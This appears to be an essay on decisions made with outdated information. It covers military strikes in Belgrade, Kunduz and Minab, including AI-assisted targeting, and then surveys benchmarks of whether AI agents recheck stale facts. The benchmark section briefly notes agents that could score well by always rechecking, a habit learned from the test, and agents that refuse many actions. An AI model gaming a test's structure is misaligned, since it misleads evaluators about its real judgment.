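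A no-strike list is a military database of sites protected from attack, such as schools, hospitals and embassies. US forces have often drawn up these lists and studied civilians' daily routines before attacks, according to *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026). Aid organizations can also submit the coordinates of their hospitals. But a site gets onto the list only if someone recognizes that it is protected. If the target database labels a school as a barracks, analysts have no obvious reason to add it, so one outdated label can defeat both safeguards.

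### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the mistake to a congressional committee that July. The CIA had meant to target the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Its officers had the street address but not the exact position, so they estimated it from the numbering on nearby streets. The method was unsuitable for aiming bombs, and it led them to the embassy.

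Planners then checked the target against databases of protected sites, which still showed the embassy in the part of the city it had left in 1996. American officials had visited the new building, but nobody had entered its location. An intelligence officer who doubted that the target was the arms agency telephoned colleagues involved in the strike, but nobody who heard about the doubt stopped it.

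Only one of these errors came from outdated information. The embassy's old address had once been right, whereas the CIA's position for the arms agency was wrong from the start. Orenstein cites Belgrade as a case of relying on a reportedly outdated map, but that explains only part of the mistake. The embassy's entry in the list of places to avoid needed an expiry date. A rule blocking attacks on targets with old records wouldn't have helped, because the CIA had worked out the target's position only recently.

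### The Kunduz hospital

On 3 October 2015, a US gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The charity counted 42 dead. General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, described the findings of the military's inquiry that November, and US Central Command (CENTCOM) released the investigation in April 2016.

The hospital was on the no-strike list, and the charity had sent its coordinates to US forces days earlier. But the crew had taken off in a hurry, without the usual briefing or the list. During the flight, a fault stopped the aircraft from receiving electronic messages. The coordinates for the intended target, a building that insurgents held, led the crew to an open field, so they looked nearby for a large building that matched the target's description and chose the hospital.

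About a minute before firing, the crew gave the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had the no-strike list but didn't notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it. Twelve minutes into the attack, Doctors Without Borders called to say its hospital was under fire. It took the headquarters and the commander on the ground another 17 minutes to realize what had happened, and by then the gunship had stopped firing.

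At Kunduz, the list was correct and up to date, the headquarters had a copy, and the people with the relevant information had a minute to compare two sets of coordinates. Software can make that comparison in well under a second, and it could have withheld permission to fire until someone resolved the match. Kunduz is therefore good evidence for blocking an attack on a listed site, but it provides little evidence about what to do with old records.

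### The Minab school

In satellite images from 2013, the building that became the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood in the same compound as a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Kumar, of Human Rights Watch, writes that the organization's review of later images found that a wall separating the two went up between February and September 2016. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that found the walls and separate entrances were completed in 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. The label "military site" was a stale judgment in the strict sense, because it had once been right.

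In 2019, an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The note never reached the people who prepared the strike, according to Torpey's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Meanwhile, the site kept passing its reviews, according to Senator Kaine's letter to the defense secretary.

The strike came more than nine years after the wall was built. A five-year schedule would have required at least one review in that time, and a three-year schedule at least three. If the reviews took place, either the reviewers didn't look at the site again or they misread what they saw. If the imagery was seven years old, as reported, it dated from about 2019, when the wall was already up and the playground had its markings. The picture on file may therefore have been recent enough to reveal the mistake to anyone who looked for it.

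CNN reported in July 2026 that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab, drawing on the same CNN reporting, adds that the alerts were part of the platform officers used to develop targets (*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). According to Common Dreams, the messages stated that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted".

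On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Tomahawk missiles struck the school that morning, during the school week. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building itself was the intended point of impact. The mission found that two munitions hit the school a short time apart. The second struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first.

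In March, Orenstein described three strikes and asked whether anyone had reassessed the target between them. If the missiles all followed a fixed program, nobody had a chance to use what the first one revealed.

The death toll is still uncertain. The UN mission gives at least 156 dead, while Woodcock and Dorsey give at least 157, including 120 pupils and at least 26 staff. Kumar wrote in April that at least 175 people had died. Accounts of the Iranian figures also differ. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* cites a state media total of 168 people, most of them children, while Cohen cites 168 children and 14 adults.

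### What officials have confirmed

Very little of this account comes from official US statements. President Trump blamed Iran in March. By July, he accepted that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was "possibly" responsible, but doubted any report could be conclusive. In September, the White House rejected the UN mission's findings, and the Pentagon still said only that it was investigating.

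A general from outside CENTCOM led the Pentagon's inquiry and, according to members of Congress, submitted a first version in April. Reuters reported a further demand for the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 15 October that advisers to the defense secretary had told staff the document would remain unpublished until after 3 November at the earliest.

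The physical facts are much better established than the decisions. Anyone can inspect commercial images of the wall and the playground, and weapons specialists identified the missile from public video. Accounts of the 2019 note, the age warnings and the commanders' reason for bypassing them all come from anonymous officials. The New Arab and Common Dreams also reported the warnings, but both were relaying CNN, so they don't confirm the claim independently. The former DIA analyst's interview supports the broader claim that much of the database was old and that people inside the agency knew it.

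### Maven's part in the strike

In March 2026, Semafor reported that its sources blamed people for the mistake, not AI. An internal military report similarly described the misidentification as a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime", according to New York Times reporting cited by Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. The blog argues that human error may be hard to separate from the AI systems involved, because these systems affect how people process intelligence and make decisions.

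Bloomberg's September investigation described more specifically how this could happen. Officials told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and helps select targets. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, though it isn't clear why.

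For a user with that expectation, the lack of a flag would have been a reason to trust the record. A warning system can do harm even when it never gives a false alarm, because people start to take the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong. It is good evidence of that only if the system checks for the problem and usually finds it.

This seems to conflict with CNN's report that the warnings existed and that commanders bypassed them. Both accounts could be true if they concern different people and different software. The alerts may have appeared in the databases and the target-development platform, where senior officers waived them, but may not have carried over with the records into Maven. A Maven user would then have seen a recommended target with no sign that someone had waived a warning about it. Web caches avoid a similar loss by sending a copy's age with the copy. A target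 record could likewise include its observation date and any waiver.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. Another source said that after the strike Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies people may have missed. These have reportedly caught some anomalies, so the software could have done at least some of the checking for stale or contradictory records.

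Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI turned the faulty intelligence into action faster and left people fewer chances to catch it, though it may not have created it. They cite reports that US forces engaged about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours, or one every 69 seconds. Bloomberg's sources likewise said that the pace left less time for further confirmation. Speed may well have removed the last chance to find the school, but slower work hadn't caught the error either. The label went uncorrected for more than nine years, most of them at a peacetime pace, and the Belgrade mistake happened without any modern AI.

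### Who answers for the age of the data

According to Orenstein, under US doctrine the DIA helps verify targets, but CENTCOM's targeting officers, its lawyers and the commander who approves the strike share responsibility for verification. In practice, a lawyer who reviews a target from the same outdated record will find it lawful. Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they all rely on one old observation.

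The Defense Department's teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, according to Torpey. CENTCOM's own team had gone from ten people to one, and none of these specialists reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

If the software's maker leaves the data to the government, the DIA leaves the final check to CENTCOM, and CENTCOM's staff expect the software to flag problems, everyone can believe that someone else has checked. The military could prevent this by requiring one named person to record when and how someone last observed the site, and by rejecting any target without that record.

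### The duty to verify

The United States hasn't ratified the treaty that requires attackers to verify their targets, but Kumar writes that it accepts the general duty to take precautions as customary law. The UN mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond mere negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, though its report isn't legally binding. Human Rights Watch (2026) had already argued in March that the reported findings couldn't amount to "a blameless mistake".

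How the commanders should be judged depends largely on what was feasible. In their favour, they had a very large number of targets to prepare, and the US had little human intelligence from southern Iran. Under the US Law of War Manual, attackers are also judged by the information available to them at the time, and the analyst's 2019 note wasn't available to the people who built the strike package.

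The arguments on the other side are stronger. The school didn't move, it had its own website, and it appeared on Google Maps. In Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, criticizes the apparent use of data more than a decade old without any check on whether civilians were there. Kumar argues that any reasonable commander would update satellite imagery regularly, because there may be no time to collect it once fighting starts.

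A rough calculation supports this. If an analyst needs one hour to find and study a recent image of a site, ten analysts working 40 hours a week could recheck 1,000 fixed sites in two and a half weeks. CENTCOM's civilian-harm team, which by then had only one analyst, would need 25 weeks. The United States helped choose when this war began, so the lack of time on the first day doesn't show that an earlier recheck was impossible. Woodcock and Dorsey warn that if very fast targeting becomes normal, militaries may start to count only very fast checks as feasible.

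Lawyers disagree more about criminal liability. Orenstein thinks that a mistake based on old database entries falls well short of the intent that the International Criminal Court's statute requires, and that dereliction of duty under US military law is the more realistic charge. Kumar points to rulings of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that treat recklessness as enough for a war crime, but acknowledges that experts disagree and that the US military generally requires a deliberate act. After Kunduz, the US military found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but did not find that they had committed war crimes, because they hadn't meant to hit a hospital.

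In a March analysis, Orenstein assumed there was no evidence that commanders had been warned about this particular misclassification. The warnings that CNN described four months later seem to have been about the age of the intelligence, so they may not have given anyone a reason to think this site was a school. But they would have given commanders a reason to doubt the label, and the law presumes that a place normally used for civilian purposes is civilian when there is doubt. A warning that commanders ignore can therefore still help a court establish what they were aware of, but it doesn't protect the people in the building.

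### Why age warnings are easy to dismiss

Suppose that a military site changes use once every 200 years on average, and that 1,000 target records are each ten years old. Under the constant-rate model, about 49 of those records are now out of date. An officer who dismisses 20 age warnings will be wrong about one site on average, and may never find out. That officer would come to believe from experience that the warnings take up time and change nothing.

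Most of the 49 sites may be empty or have some other military use. If one in ten of them now holds civilians, about five of the 1,000 warnings concern a place like the Minab school. All 1,000 warnings look the same, so an officer can't use them to tell which five those are. If the former DIA analyst is right that records commonly went years without review, the real warnings may have had a similar weakness.

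A warning that a target's file contradicts another source would be more useful. Software could compare each target's coordinates with public maps, which showed the Minab school. Suppose this comparison flags 80% of the sites that civilians now occupy and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 14 of the 1,000 sites, and civilians would occupy four of those. An officer has time to check 14 sites, and would be much less likely to dismiss a warning that names a school than one that gives only the age of a file.

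The two kinds of warning work best together, because public maps also go out of date and omit many places. A record that nothing contradicts may be one that nobody has checked.

### What a block would change

Under the blocking view, officers couldn't put an expired record on a strike list until someone had observed the site again. That rule would have prevented the strike in Minab if the analyst making the new observation had recognized a school. The analyst might not have, since reviewers may already have looked at an image that showed the change. The rule also has to require a new observation, because the repeated revalidation of the site would have satisfied a rule that required only a new confirmation.

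A block on expired records should work differently for the no-strike list. Officers should stop relying on an expired target record as grounds for an attack, but they should keep treating a site with an expired no-strike entry as protected until a recheck shows that it no longer is. In Belgrade, someone would also have had to confirm where the embassy was, because protecting its old address did not protect the new one.

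The main drawback of blocking is delay. Troops under fire can't wait an hour for an analyst, but an age limit wouldn't block an attack on a target they are watching, because their observation of it is current. The limit would mostly delay attacks on fixed sites from a database, which officers can recheck weeks in advance. The hard case is an old site that suddenly becomes urgent, such as a disused base from which a missile may be about to launch. A commander might reasonably act on partial information in that case, and a block with no exceptions could lead to deaths.

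So any practical block will have an override, and commanders under pressure will use it. If one signature can release 1,000 expired targets at once, the block is no better than a warning. Suppose instead that a senior officer must spend five minutes approving each override separately and writing down a reason. Releasing 1,000 targets would then take that officer 83 hours, while a team of analysts could share the rechecks. Overriding would still be quick for a single urgent target, but for a long list it would be slower than rechecking. This design would make the most difference during a rush to supply many targets, which is what CNN's sources describe.

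Senior officers could still order staff to switch the block off or raise the age limit, or accept a glance at an old picture as a new observation. A block can't make an organization care about the answer, but it does require someone to make and sign the decision to take a shortcut that could otherwise go unrecorded.

### Records that would settle the question

Minab is only one case, and it became public because the warnings failed. If an age warning led an officer to recheck a site and remove it from the list, no journalist would have heard about it. None of the three cases involved a block on expired records, so the argument for such a block rests on what it would probably have done.

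The most useful evidence would be records showing what share of the targets carried a warning, how many flagged targets officers rechecked, and whether commanders waived the remaining warnings individually or in bulk. If officers rechecked most flagged targets and the school was a rare exception, better warnings might be enough. If commanders waived nearly all the warnings in bulk, the case for a block would be very strong.

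To measure how error rates vary with the age of the data, analysts could group the sites struck on the first day by the time since someone had last observed them, then count how many in each group were not what the record described. About 1,000 strikes would be enough to reveal a large difference. If half the records were recent with an error rate of 1%, and half were old with an error rate of 5%, the expected counts would be 5 errors and 25, a gap that chance would very rarely produce. The comparison would be biased if officers had already rechecked the most doubtful of the old records, so analysts would need to count those separately.

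That count depends on carefully studying what each strike hit. The US military's usual procedure includes a third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all relevant imagery and other intelligence. By early July nobody had ordered this stage for Minab, according to Cohen's sources. A US official replied that the formal investigation was meant to replace it. The sources also said CENTCOM had restricted access to interviews with those involved that could have helped commanders still choosing targets to avoid the same mistake.

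As a further test, the Pentagon could run the original target list through Palantir's new features to see whether they flag the school and how many other sites they flag. If they flag the school and a dozen other sites, a good warning was possible in February. If they flag hundreds, officers would probably dismiss those flags as well. The Pentagon could publish these counts, and the error rates for each age group, without naming any targets.

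## How to measure whether an agent rechecks at the right time

An agent can recheck too rarely or too often, so a test needs a standard for when it should recheck. Researchers disagree about what that standard should be. Some compare the agent's choice with what people would want it to do. Others look only at whether its final action fits the actual situation. Others assign a penalty to each error and each recheck, and prefer the agent with the lowest total.

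The same behavior can be right by one of these standards and wrong by another. Suppose an agent last checked a clinic's address ten days ago, and such addresses change once every 50 days on average. The agent books a taxi without rechecking. A trip to the wrong address would cost 20, while a recheck would cost 5 and catch 90% of changes. If most people would have wanted the agent to recheck first, it was wrong by their standard, whether or not the clinic had moved. Judged by its final action, it was right only if the clinic had not moved. Judged by expected cost, it was right either way, because a recheck would have cost 5 and saved only about 3.30 on average.

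Scoring only the final action rewards luck. An agent can't tell before its first check whether a hidden change has happened. Wang and colleagues, who built AMV-Guard, therefore compare the agent's choices with those of an ideal planner that has the same information, not one that knows whether the change happened.

Conversely, scoring only the decision to check misses cases where the agent checks and still answers wrongly. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested agents in conversations that a user resumes after the date of a scheduled event has passed. Across 940 responses, agents reliably checked the clock when the prompt left out the date, but they often still described the past appointment as upcoming.

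### TicToc

*Temporal Blindness in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, October 2025, revised April 2026) measures how well agents' rechecks match people's preferences. The revised version of its test, TicToc, has 76 scenarios and 1,864 conversations. In each conversation, the agent has already looked something up with a tool, and the user then asks a question that depends on the result. The agent can answer from the old result or call the tool again.

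The scenarios fall into three classes by how quickly the facts change. Cheng and colleagues made three versions of every conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. The table shows the average gaps.

| Class | Example | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low time sensitivity | Airline baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Medium | Hotel room availability | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
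| High | Live auction prices | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

An agent therefore can't do well by applying one age limit to everything.

At least five people rated each of the resulting 5,592 samples on a four-point scale, judging whether a direct answer or a new tool call was better. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 samples with a clear enough preference and split them into "recheck" and "do not recheck" cases. The groups have 1,904 and 1,112 samples, but it is uncertain which is which because the main text reverses the score labels where it describes the split. An appendix gives the order that fits the rest of the paper, with 0 for a direct answer and 3 for a tool call.

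With groups of unequal size, ordinary accuracy would be misleading. An agent that always rechecked would score 63% or 37%, depending on which group is larger. Cheng and colleagues instead use the normalized alignment rate. If a is the share of "recheck" cases in which the agent rechecks, and b is the share of "do not recheck" cases in which it rechecks anyway, the rate is

(a + (1 − b))/2.

An agent that always rechecks has a = 1 and b = 1, so it scores 50%. An agent that never rechecks, or that decides by tossing a coin, also scores 50%. To score higher, an agent has to recheck more often when people want it to than when they don't.

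Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, no model exceeded 65%. Most models responded to the timestamps by rechecking more often in both groups, which raises both a and b and so barely improves the score. Stating the elapsed time directly, as in "2 minutes passed", added at most four points, and only for a few models, so difficulty subtracting dates wasn't the main obstacle. Models rechecked more in longer conversations, even when the elapsed time was similar. They may have been using the number of messages as a rough substitute for elapsed time.

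A general reminder that the environment might have changed had almost no effect. A longer prompt with worked examples helped o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI reasoning models from 2025, a good deal, but did little for most other models. One example was measuring a plant's soil moisture again after four days but not after five minutes.

Training worked better. Cheng and colleagues trained five small open models on pairs of preferred and rejected responses from 50 of the scenarios, then tested them on the other 26. All five improved greatly, so models can learn this skill and apply it to kinds of fact not in the training examples.

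The comparison with people isn't entirely fair to the untrained models, because annotators had instructions to pay special attention to the time elapsed and consider how quickly the information changes, while the models got no such advice in the main test. TicToc also counts any attempt to call a tool, even a wrong call, and doesn't follow the conversation to a final action. It can show whether an agent rechecks when people would want it to, but not whether those rechecks prevent mistakes.

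### Matched episodes

Testers need pairs of episodes that are identical except that a fact changes in one and stays the same in the other. In Nakayashiki's test of agents that inherited old memories, the first prompts in the two versions were exactly the same. Forcing the agent to check the critical memory greatly improved its decisions when that memory was outdated. When the memory was still right, the check changed scores by at most two points in the four main runs. The improvement therefore came from the correction that the check revealed, not from the act of checking.

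*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a test can mislead when it includes only one version of an ambiguous situation. An agent submits a request, such as a booking, and gets an ambiguous reply. The request has gone through in one version but not in the other, so no fixed response works in both. Fifteen open-weight models completed 70 of 180 tasks when the reply was clear. When it was ambiguous, they completed 67 of 180 if the request had gone through and 14 of 180 if it hadn't. Testing only the first version would have made ambiguity seem almost harmless. In 235 of the 310 episodes where the ambiguous reply appeared, the agents neither looked up the result successfully nor retried successfully.

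In a set of 40 tasks, Liu and colleagues reverse the usual order by altering a document before the agent starts, letting the agent read the altered text, and then restoring the original. This lets them reuse questions with known answers. But a model that remembers the answer from training could give it without looking again, so a right answer alone wouldn't show that the agent had rechecked. Their test also fails an agent if the outdated text remains in its record of the task.

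Testers should also use several lengths of elapsed time and vary them separately from the length of the conversation. If old observations always come with long conversations, an agent that only counts messages will appear to track elapsed time.

### Counting stale actions and needless rechecks

Agents with similar success rates can differ greatly in safety. On simulated phone tasks, Wang and colleagues found that an agent that never checked completed 68.2% of tasks with a harm rate of 68.8%, while one that checked everything possible completed 74.6% with a harm rate of 28.0%. AMV-Guard completed 73.9% with a harm rate of 7.0%, and its checking overhead was 38% lower than that of checking everything. But it allowed only 44% of proposed actions, compared with 63% when the agent checked everything, so a test should also count refusals.

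An agent can also act wrongly for reasons other than a missing recheck. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) examined 55 episodes in which an agent's memory system had supplied the correct, latest value. The agent acted on that value in only 30. If a test counted the other 25 as staleness errors, developers would try to fix the wrong problem.

A recheck should count as needless when its expected saving was lower than its cost. Counting every recheck that found no change would penalize an agent for taking sensible precautions. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), a study of how models rely on imperfect partners, compares expected savings with costs for 74 decisions about whether to pay for a test. Testing had the lower expected cost in 42 of them, and skipping the test did in the other 32. In one case, a test would have reduced later costs by about 0.05 on average, but its fee was 0.30.

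An example shows why these counts need weights. Suppose an agent faces 100 decisions about facts that each change once in 50 days on average. It last checked half of the facts 35 days ago, so each has about a 50% chance of having changed. It checked the other half 12 hours ago, so each of those has about a 1% chance. A recheck carries a penalty of 5 and always detects any change. Whether the penalty for acting on a stale fact is 15 or 200, the agent should recheck only the facts it last checked 35 days ago.

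Agent A rechecks 40 of the 50 old facts and none of the 50 recent ones. Agent B rechecks all 50 old facts and 10 of the recent ones. Both make the right choice 90 times out of 100 and have a normalized alignment rate of 90%.

| Agent | Rechecks | Expected stale actions | Total cost if each costs 15 | Total cost if each costs 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5.5 | 282.50 | 1,300 |
| B | 60 | 0.4 | 306 | 380 |
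| Always rechecks | 100 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Never rechecks | 0 | 25.5 | 382.50 | 5,100 |

Agent A's total penalty is slightly lower than B's when each mistake carries a small penalty, but more than three times B's when each carries a large one. With the large penalty, A also does worse than an agent that always rechecks, although that agent's alignment rate is only 50%.

The mix of cases also affects which agent costs less. Suppose the agents keep the same error rates in a job with 1,000 decisions, of which only 20 concern old facts. Agent B makes 196 needless rechecks, while A misses only four useful ones. Even with stale actions at 200 each, A costs 2,440 and B costs 2,648. Testers should therefore publish the two error rates separately, so that a hospital and a taxi firm can each apply their own costs and mix of cases.

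### Agents that keep notes while the world changes

An agent that works in the same place for months also has to correct its notes, or it will repeat its mistake on the next task. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ReScopeBench, which has 352 tasks in 18 simulated environments, such as a cinema booking service and a railway ticket office. An agent works through 16 to 32 tasks in each environment and keeps notes on where things are and which rules apply. Between tasks, 26 unannounced changes make some of those notes wrong.

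In one example, a delivery directory moves but the delivery policy stays the same. The agent may find the new directory and finish the task but leave the old path in its notes, or it may rewrite the whole entry and lose the policy. Either way it would get full marks for the task, so Huang and colleagues score the notes as well. They also limit the agent's resources, because otherwise it could rediscover everything for every task and never need to know which notes were out of date.

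Notes were very useful on average. Gemini-4-Argon, the strongest of the 20 models, scored 81.1 with its notes and 25.9 without them, but it scored 50.4 with notes on the first task after a change. No model had recorded more than 37.6% of the required updates by the end of that task.

Huang and colleagues also followed 487 cases in which an agent's notes had been right before the change. Over four tasks, the share of outdated content the agents replaced rose from 21% to 65%, while they kept about 90% of what was still true. Some of the delay was unavoidable because evidence of the change sometimes appeared only in later tasks. The agents' main weakness was failing to correct outdated notes, rather than discarding accurate ones.

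More activity didn't always mean better notes. GPT-5.5 used its tools more after a change but tried to update its notes slightly less often. GPT-6 Astra judged the contents of all the notes, including its own, so small differences between models warrant some caution.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice that a hidden rule has changed. The rule determines which of four responses is best in each case, such as how strongly to react to a security alert. The agent can learn the rule by trying cases of its own. Partway through, the benchmark replaces one factor in the rule and reverses the effect of another without telling the agent. In a matched version, the rule stays the same.

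Gemini-3.8-Flash scored highest, with 67.3 on a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100. GPT-6 Sol was second with 61.9. The average score across eight models was 6.2 points higher when the rule stayed fixed. For the six models that had learned something useful, scores fell by an average of 26.9 points right after the rule changed and never fully recovered. In 36% of the relevant episodes, agents described the rule in exactly the same way before and after it changed.

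The number of rechecks is a poor measure of skill, since a recheck helps only if the agent picks an informative case and interprets the result correctly. When Wang, Lai and colleagues set a minimum number of trials, the average number per episode rose from 33.9 to 53.8, but the average score fell by 2.0 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated more of its old trials after a change than Gemini-3.8-Flash did (16 compared with 10), yet it identified less of what had changed. The test's main score also doesn't penalize needless trials.

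### Slow agents and agents that don't look

An agent may act on outdated information because it never rechecked, or because the situation changed while it was reasoning. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) describes real-time environments in which an action takes effect when the model produces it, even if the situation has changed since the model began to reason. A test in which the environment keeps changing during reasoning can therefore catch failures that faster hardware would fix, and testers need to separate these from poor judgment about when to recheck.

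*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated smartphone whose clock keeps running while the model thinks and writes. In one task, the agent messages some colleagues and has to order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes. The paper compares results on the same timed tasks with and without the delay caused by the model. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, completed none of the tasks with the delay and 34.4% without it. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 8.1% with the delay and 26.7% without it.

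Slowness therefore explains every task that GPT-5 failed in the first mode but passed in the second, but it still failed about two-thirds of the tasks with the delay removed. Those failures could come from poor timing or from other difficulties with the task. Gaia2 also can't show whether an agent rechecks too often, because it notifies agents of important events and has no penalty for extra reading except the time it takes. The models date from 2025, and newer ones do fairly well on some timed tasks. In *Words to World* (2026), Claude Opus 5 met every time-related requirement in 10 of 15 tasks when it ran in Claude Code but did worse in two other programs, so such a test partly measures the surrounding software.

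*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used three video games that keep moving while the model thinks. An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 with plenty of time per move, but 0.05 with an eighth as much. In Snake, the agent crashed into a wall because the snake had moved on while it was planning. Looking more often would hardly help this agent, since each new plan would also be out of date by the time it was ready.

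Wen and colleagues instead ran two models side by side. One planned at length, while the other read the unfinished plan, looked at the latest state of the game and chose the next move. When time pressure rose by the same amount, the pair's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58.

The same approach would work for an agent that books appointments. Testers could run each episode once with the clock running and once with the world frozen while the model thinks. If the agent books the old address only when the clock is running, it is too slow. If it also books the old address when the change comes between two of its steps and it has time to look, it is failing to recheck when it should.

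### Limits of these tests

All of these tests use simulated worlds or conversations, and their designers decide how often things change. ReScopeBench has about one change for every 14 tasks. An agent that does well there has learned, at best, to handle that rate, and it might recheck far too much in an archive or far too little in an emergency room. Wang, Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their hidden rules are much simpler than real environments. High scores are therefore weaker evidence than failures, which are probably informative because an agent that misses a change in a simple world is unlikely to do better in a complicated one.

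If a fact changes in every test, an agent can learn to expect the change. EnvOS and STT-Arena are useful for testing whether agents cope with a change, but an agent trained only on episodes like these could score well by rechecking everything. Adding an equal number of episodes without a change doesn't fully solve this. If a stale action costs 20 and a recheck catches 90% of changes, each recheck saves 9 on average when half of the episodes contain a change. If a recheck costs 5, always rechecking is therefore the best policy in the test. But if only 2% of real cases involve a change, a recheck saves 0.36 on average, less than the 5 it costs, so the same policy wastes money.

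Testers can run two sets of episodes, one where changes are common and one where they are rare, and give the agent enough experience of each to tell them apart. A good agent should recheck less often when changes are rare. If it rechecks equally often in both sets, it has probably learned a habit from the test. Copying the real rate of change would take more episodes. At a rate of 2%, testers would need 2,500 episodes to get 50 with a change.

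People also disagree about when an agent should look again. Cheng and colleagues dropped 2,576 of their 5,592 samples (46%) because the annotators had no clear preference. The models did badly even on the clear cases that remained, but dropping the others also removed the borderline cases, where the timing of a recheck is hardest to get right. Some of the disagreement may come from people imagining different stakes. Someone picturing a cheap hotel room could reasonably answer the same question differently from someone picturing the last room available before a wedding.

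If each scenario stated how much harm a mistake would do, testers could see how much of the disagreement about rechecking comes from different assumptions about that harm. Where people still disagree, testers could keep the scenario and record the share of people who would recheck. If an agent never rechecks in cases where 90% of people would, it is making an obvious mistake. Rechecking in about half of the cases that divide people evenly is not an obvious mistake.
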